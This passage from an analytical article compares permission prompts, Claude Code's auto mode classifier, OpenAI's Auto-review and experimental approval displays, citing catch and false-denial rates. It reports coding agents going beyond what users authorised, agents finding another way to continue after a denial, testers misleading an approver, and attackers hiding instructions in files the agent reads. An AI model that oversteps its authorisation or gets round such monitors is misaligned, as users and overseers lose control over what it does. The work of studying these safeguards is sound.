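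The program predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those where it was confident. It could leave the uncertain cases to the person. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier choices from the person, and choices from one to four earlier tasks raised that by 10.8%.

These figures measure agreement with what people chose, not with what a careful person would have chosen. The participants often shared more data than necessary. When they wrongly believed a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Only 18.7% of them made appropriate choices for at least 90% of the data. A program trained on such choices will learn to overshare too.

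The same problem would be worse with an agent's commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that approved everything would match their decisions 97% of the time but catch no bad requests. If people approve by habit, a program that predicts their decisions well makes the habit permanent, and they lose the chance to notice a bad request on a more attentive day. A company could avoid this by training the program on decisions that experts have checked, but the program would then predict the experts' judgement instead of the user's.

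### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's automatic approver, auto mode, uses a language model that Anthropic calls a classifier to check actions, but many actions skip this check. Tools that only read or search files skip it, as do actions that the user's rules allow, although auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. The agent can also create and edit files in the project folder without a check, because developers can inspect these changes later with version control, which keeps earlier versions of a program.

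The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web access, connections to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and the launch of other agents to help with the task.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the first stage would block the action, the second considers the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. In both stages, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, since an attacker may have hidden instructions in them.

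When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A developer who isn't watching may therefore miss both the agent's actions and its blocked attempts.

Anthropic tested the first version on three sets of actions. The "overeager" actions came from real sessions in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

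| | Wrongly blocked, of 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false denials from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the program's shared history.

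### Does auto mode catch more than people do?

The 17% miss rate represents about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate on actions like these is roughly 9% to 30%, which corresponds to a catch rate of 70% to 91%.

That range is higher than most catch rates from experiments with people. Participants who decided on every action in Yan's study blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and players of the browser game caught about two-thirds of the threats. But the actions differed in each case. Anthropic also found its 52 examples in sessions where an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

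In Anthropic's later coding test, people and auto mode reviewed the same commands. The testers denied 13.6% of them, and auto mode blocked 89%. The gap is probably smaller in real work, where people have their own code to protect. Unlike the testers' catch rate, auto mode's did not fall over a session.

Adding a human check to auto mode would have helped little. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers denied only 6 of those, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had been as good at spotting these commands as the other commands, they would have denied about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people too.

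More recent evidence also favours auto mode, but has similar limitations. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode was optional then, so the people who chose it may have worked differently or on different tasks.

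Apollo Research, an AI safety company, added artificial attacks to records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's environment. Anthropic did not report whether false denials increased.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the earlier version and found a miss rate of 81%, compared with Anthropic's 17%. Its tasks deliberately left it unclear how far the agent could go. The paper attributes the difference in miss rates to the different kind of work, not to an error in Anthropic's figure.

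OpenAI's automatic approver, Auto-review, checks actions that would leave the Codex sandbox. In the sample of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720, approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found another way to continue after four of the denials and asked a person for approval after the other three. Those three requests were probably more doubtful than most, which may help the person take them seriously. But someone who has seen none of the other 9,997 actions may not know enough about the work to judge these three.

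Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented examples of overeager actions and approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved. The second figure assumes that every employee approval was correct, including any careless ones. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review, and warn that it cannot be relied on against an agent that deliberately hides its aims.

Both companies present their automatic approvers as an alternative to running without checks or routinely clicking "approve". Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, and still advises them to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

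### Showing people better evidence

A company can also keep the request and improve what it displays. Hossain and colleagues tested four displays with 20 people each, in an experiment where half of the requests were bad. The first display gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as which file the agent would send. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement of what the action would do, for example that it would send the auditor a file built from full invoices.

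The last two columns of the table are calculated from the results.

| Display | Catch rate | False-denial rate | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Stated consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds | 1.8 | 0.2 |

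Catch rates rose as the display improved, but people also took longer and denied more acceptable requests. They became better at telling acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, and more willing to deny either kind. Between the first display and the last, the improvement in telling them apart would have raised the catch rate from 45% to about 55% on its own. The rest of the increase came from the greater willingness to deny.

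There is stronger evidence for showing more information than for rearranging it. Between the first and third displays, the catch rate rose by 22.5 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 5 to 40 if one person's decisions correlate as assumed earlier. Stating the consequence reduced approvals of bad requests by another 7.9 points after adjustment, but the interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People decided about five seconds faster with the stated consequence than with the log. When the violation depended on several connected steps, they approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either display.

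The benefit would probably be smaller where bad requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were bad and the rates stayed the same, people would catch about three more bad requests with the last display than with the first, but they would also wrongly deny 58 more good ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying the share of bad requests in future experiments.

In ten minutes, a person could answer about 37 requests with the short description, but only 18 with the stated consequence. A company that wants people to use the additional evidence may therefore need to send them fewer requests.

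People may also rely too much on a statement that is wrong. The experiment could not test this because it showed participants only correct statements. In a separate test without participants, the program behind the display recognised 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who trusts the program could easily approve the violations it missed.

### Letting people choose how much to allow

Another display lets people set the limits of a permission when they grant it. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, a program to replace the usual choice between allowing a tool once and allowing it always. If an agent wants to search a sales folder, the user can allow searches of that folder only. Later searches there run without a request, but the program requests approval again if the agent tries to search the user's whole home folder.

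Sixteen people each did three comparable tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual prompts. They granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual prompts. With ConLeash, 41.9% of the agent's actions ran without a request because earlier permissions covered them. Participants felt better informed with ConLeash and rated the decisions as more efficient, and 15 of the 16 preferred it.

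These results show that people were willing to use narrower permissions. They don't show that people made better decisions, because the study reports choices and ratings but no catch rates or false-denial rates. People can feel in control while approving actions that nobody asked for, as Yan's participants did.

Li and colleagues also applied ConLeash to records of 50 real sessions, in which 291 of 1,435 actions went beyond what the user had previously allowed. ConLeash detected 278 of these, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped only 6. But auto mode checks whether actions are dangerous, not whether they exceed earlier permissions. Many of the 291 may have been harmless, such as an edit in a second folder that the user also wanted changed. ConLeash would still have requested approval for nearly one action in five, leaving the user to recognise which requests were bad.
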